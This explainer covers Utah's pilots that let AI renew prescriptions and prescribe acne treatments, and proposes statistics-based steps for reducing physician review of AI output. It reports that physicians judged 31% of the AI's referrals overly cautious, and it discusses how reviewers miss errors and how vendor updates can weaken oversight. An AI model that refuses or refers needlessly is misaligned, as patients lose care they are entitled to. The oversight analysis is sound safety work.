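The table compares Doctronic with two other companies. Legion Health renews psychiatric drugs, and Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve every prescription before release | First 250 | First 250 | First 100 |
| Physicians review every decision afterward | Next 1,000 | Next 1,000 | Up to the 500th |
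| Later review | 5–10% each month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Doctronic's agreement requires physicians to approve the first 250 patients' renewals before these are sent to the pharmacy, then review the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterward. The rule has since changed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to the next stage of review separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the change.

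Counting by group is clearly better than keeping a single total, under which 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets could have ended advance review for blood thinners too. But a group can still be too broad. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as the much riskier blood thinner apixaban. If the groups follow those classes, enough aspirin renewals could end advance review for apixaban.

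Counting prescriptions is worse than counting patients because someone who takes three drugs can count three times. Counting only filled prescriptions could also leave out the AI's worst recommendations, since a renewal that a physician blocks never reaches a pharmacy. A clinic should count every decision the AI makes and record how many patients those decisions involve.

The amount of review in the second phase is less clear. The agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample at that stage. If physicians review only the sample, they will check about 100 of those cases instead of 1,000.

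#### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla's AI has a harder task than Doctronic's because it assesses the patient and chooses the treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports the stages in the table, with physicians approving every prescription for the first 100 patients. The state describes a stricter first stage, in which two physicians must independently approve each prescription. The company can apply to advance only after "hundreds of cases", so 100 patients may not be enough. The state also describes the later review as monthly rather than weekly, covering at least 10% of cases.

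The low stakes offset some of the difficulty. The AI can prescribe only creams and gels such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The state calls these conditions hard stops, and Nolla can't advance if its AI has missed one. The wrong acne cream usually causes mild harm that develops slowly, so a physician who finds the mistake a few days later can still correct it.

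### What Utah has found so far

About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Physicians were still approving every renewal, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had graded all the cases in which its AI and a physician disagreed as between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

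Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and block the dispensing of controlled substances. A clean record among ordinary patients is weak evidence that the system resists misuse, because few of them try to trick it.

The office had no robust evidence of benefit, because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. It had heard anecdotes about 24-hour service, support for several languages and more thorough medical histories.

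The state released five months of results in May, and Fierce Healthcare reports the main figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each one agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

The 97% figure is biased upward, because the second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned. Reviewing the approved cases again might have revealed renewals that the first physician should also have questioned. Neither figure would meet the 98% that Legion needs, though Legion's narrower list of drugs may make agreement easier. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review.

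Physicians considered 31% of the clinical referrals they received from the AI overly cautious. Seven months into the pilot, physicians were still approving every renewal before release, so Utah did not yet have data on what happens when they stop.

### The argument over the pilot

State officials argue that patients are already harmed because they can't renew their medicines. Their memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because people don't take medicines as prescribed. Expired prescriptions are only one reason for this, so the pilot could prevent only a fraction of those deaths. The officials also point out that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. Covering doctors approve them from a queue, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. The comparison is fair, but a pharmacist at the counter can see and talk to the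 patient.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good defense of the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's worry about later phases, when the AI will send renewals to pharmacies by itself.

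John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objects to removing the physician at all. In Nolan (2026), *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, Whyte argues that even routine care needs someone who can recognize when a case isn't routine, and that a small error rate can harm many people at scale. He is right about scale, but the same is true of doctors who approve refills in bulk. His other point depends on whether the reviewing physician notices the unusual case, which a clinic can test.

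Doctronic told Nolan that its AI matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to the company's proposal to the state, this figure comes from treatment plans in 500 urgent care consultations, which is a different task from renewals. In the renewal pilot, the first physician agreed with the AI 91% of the time.

Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports the view of Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, that the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand". Mello was concerned that little was known about the AI's performance, that nobody planned an independent evaluation, and that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for harm.

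Utah has since acted on much of this. Besides starting the independent review, the office proposed in May that Doctronic delete its malpractice disclaimer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using such a disclaimer. Mello explained in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it remains unsettled whether a court would hold the AI's maker responsible as it would a doctor who signed the prescription.

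Mello also worries that patients will miss preventive care, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring them in for checkups. Doctronic's agreement limits how many refills a patient can get before seeing a clinician, which should preserve some of those visits.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose physicians check n independent cases and find no serious errors. If the AI's true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

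(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A higher error rate is still possible, but it would produce an error-free run less than one time in 20.

The bound 3/n assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only a share c, the chance that a case contains a serious error that the reviewer catches is p × c, and the bound becomes 3/(c × n). The last column uses the catch rate of about one third from the simulation of portal messages. Physicians checking renewals against a fixed list of questions may catch a larger share.

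| Cases with no serious error found | Upper bound if reviewers catch every error | Upper bound if they catch a third |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Doctronic's founders said tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the service in its first year. A serious error rate of 0.3% would mean 60 serious errors in 20,000 renewals. Finding no serious errors in 1,000 cases wouldn't rule out that rate, even if the reviewer missed nothing. One serious error among the first 250 cases would raise the upper bound on the rate from 1.2% to about 1.9%.

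A clean record is even weaker evidence about rare dangers. If only five of Nolla's first 100 patients have a condition that should block treatment, and the AI spots all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. Testing the AI on several hundred invented patients with such conditions would give a much better estimate without putting anyone at risk.

#### When the software changes

Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates, and one of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more renewals. Suppose the system began approving the 31% of referrals that physicians considered overly cautious. If that share held for every request the AI had declined, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. About one in nine approvals would then be of a kind that the old version had sent to a physician, so the old record of approvals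 wouldn't cover them.

After an update, a clinic can keep some of its evidence by running the new version of the AI on saved cases and having a clinician review those where the decision changes. This won't test whether the new version asks patients good questions, since the saved conversations contain only the old version's questions. The clinic should also return to advance review for a while after any change to how the AI interviews patients.

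#### When the patients change

Utah's office acknowledges that it doesn't know how the people who choose the service differ from other patients. Early users may be younger or healthier than later ones. Suppose the AI makes a serious error with 0.05% of patients who take one or two drugs and 1% of those who take many. If only 5% of the first 1,000 patients take many drugs, the AI has more than a one in three chance of making no serious errors among them all. If patients who take many drugs later make up 40% of the total, the overall error rate rises to 0.43%, above the 0.3% bound.

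The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. If 100 patients account for 250 prescriptions, the evidence could be closer to 100 cases than 250, because one missed kidney problem can make several of a patient's renewals unsafe.

### A procedure for reducing review

The procedure below applies these lessons to a clinic's own AI messages. No one has tested it as a whole.

#### Set the tolerable error rate first

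A clinic should write down the highest rate of serious errors it would accept before it looks at any results. Otherwise, it will be tempted to accept whatever rate it finds. This limit should differ by type of message. One way to set it is to use the decision rule described earlier to find the error rate at which advance review stops being worthwhile.

Clinicians' own error rate is another useful benchmark. To measure it, a clinic can mix clinicians' replies with the AI's replies, hide who wrote each one, and have the same reviewers grade them all. This would also test the claim by Utah's officials that ordinary renewals get little scrutiny.

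The tolerable rate determines how many clean cases the clinic needs. Suppose it wants to stop advance review of messages explaining normal cholesterol results and would accept serious errors in 0.5% of them. If its reviewers made no mistakes, it would need 3/0.005, or 600, clean cases.

#### Test the reviewers with planted errors

A clinic can plant errors to measure what share its reviewers catch. If they catch half, the clinic needs 1,200 clean cases instead of the 600 it would need if they caught every error. At 50 messages a week, that takes 24 weeks. If they catch 80%, it needs only 750 cases, or 15 weeks, so a clinic can reduce review sooner by first helping its reviewers catch more errors.

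The measured catch rate is uncertain, so it is safer to use the low end of its range. High agreement between the AI and its reviewers is a poor substitute for measuring the catch rate, because automation bias also raises agreement.

#### Loosen one category at a time

A category should be narrow enough that its cases carry similar risks. "Blood thinners" is too broad if it includes both aspirin and apixaban, and "test results" is far too broad. The clinic should begin with categories where a late correction would still help, and keep reviewing in advance any message that tells a patient a new symptom can wait.

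The first reduction is to have a clinician review every message soon after it goes to the patient, ideally the same day, instead of beforehand. Once this stage has produced enough clean cases, not counting those from earlier stages, the clinic can review only a sample. The person who approves each reduction shouldn't be responsible for cutting the cost of the inbox. In Utah, the company can't move Doctronic to the next phase without the state's approval.

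#### Keep reading random samples

The sample has to be large enough for reviewers to find a problem quickly. Suppose a clinic releases 1,000 messages a month in one category, the rate of serious errors jumps to 2%, and reviewers catch a third of the errors they read. Reviewers have a 28% chance of catching a serious error in the first month if they read a 5% sample, and a 49% chance if they read 10%. Even with the larger sample, they have a 13% chance of catching no serious errors for three months, by which time about 60 patients have received a seriously faulty message.

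Small categories need a minimum number of reviewed cases as well as a percentage, because 10% of 40 messages is only four. The sample should include cases that the AI passed to a human, which would show whether the AI has started passing on too few.

#### Decide in advance what restores full review

For its new acne and physical therapy pilots, Utah requires a company to report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. The company must then pause the AI's independent decisions and return to physician review of every case. A clinic could restore full review of a category when any of these happens:

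- a patient comes to serious harm, or could easily have done, after an AI message.
- the AI misses a hard stop, such as pregnancy.
- the random sample reveals more serious errors than the tolerable rate allows.
- the vendor changes the model, its instructions or the information it can see.
- the clinic adds a new group of patients, a new drug or a new language.
- reviewers' catch rate on planted errors falls well below the rate used to justify the change.

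When an error triggers full review, clinicians should also look back at recent messages in the same category and contact anyone who may have received the same bad advice.

After a failure, the clinic should keep the old errors in its count rather than start again from zero, unless it has found their cause, fixed it, and tested the fix on similar cases. If the true error rate is 1.2%, any one attempt has only a 5% chance of producing 250 clean cases in a row, but a clinic that restarts after every failure has about a 40% chance of getting such a run within ten attempts.

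Returning to full review also requires clinicians to check every message, and a clinic that has moved its reviewers to other work may not have enough of them at short notice. It should name in advance the clinicians who would take over and practice the switch once or twice a year. If those clinicians aren't available when something goes wrong, the clinic has to turn the AI off for that category and answer patients without it.
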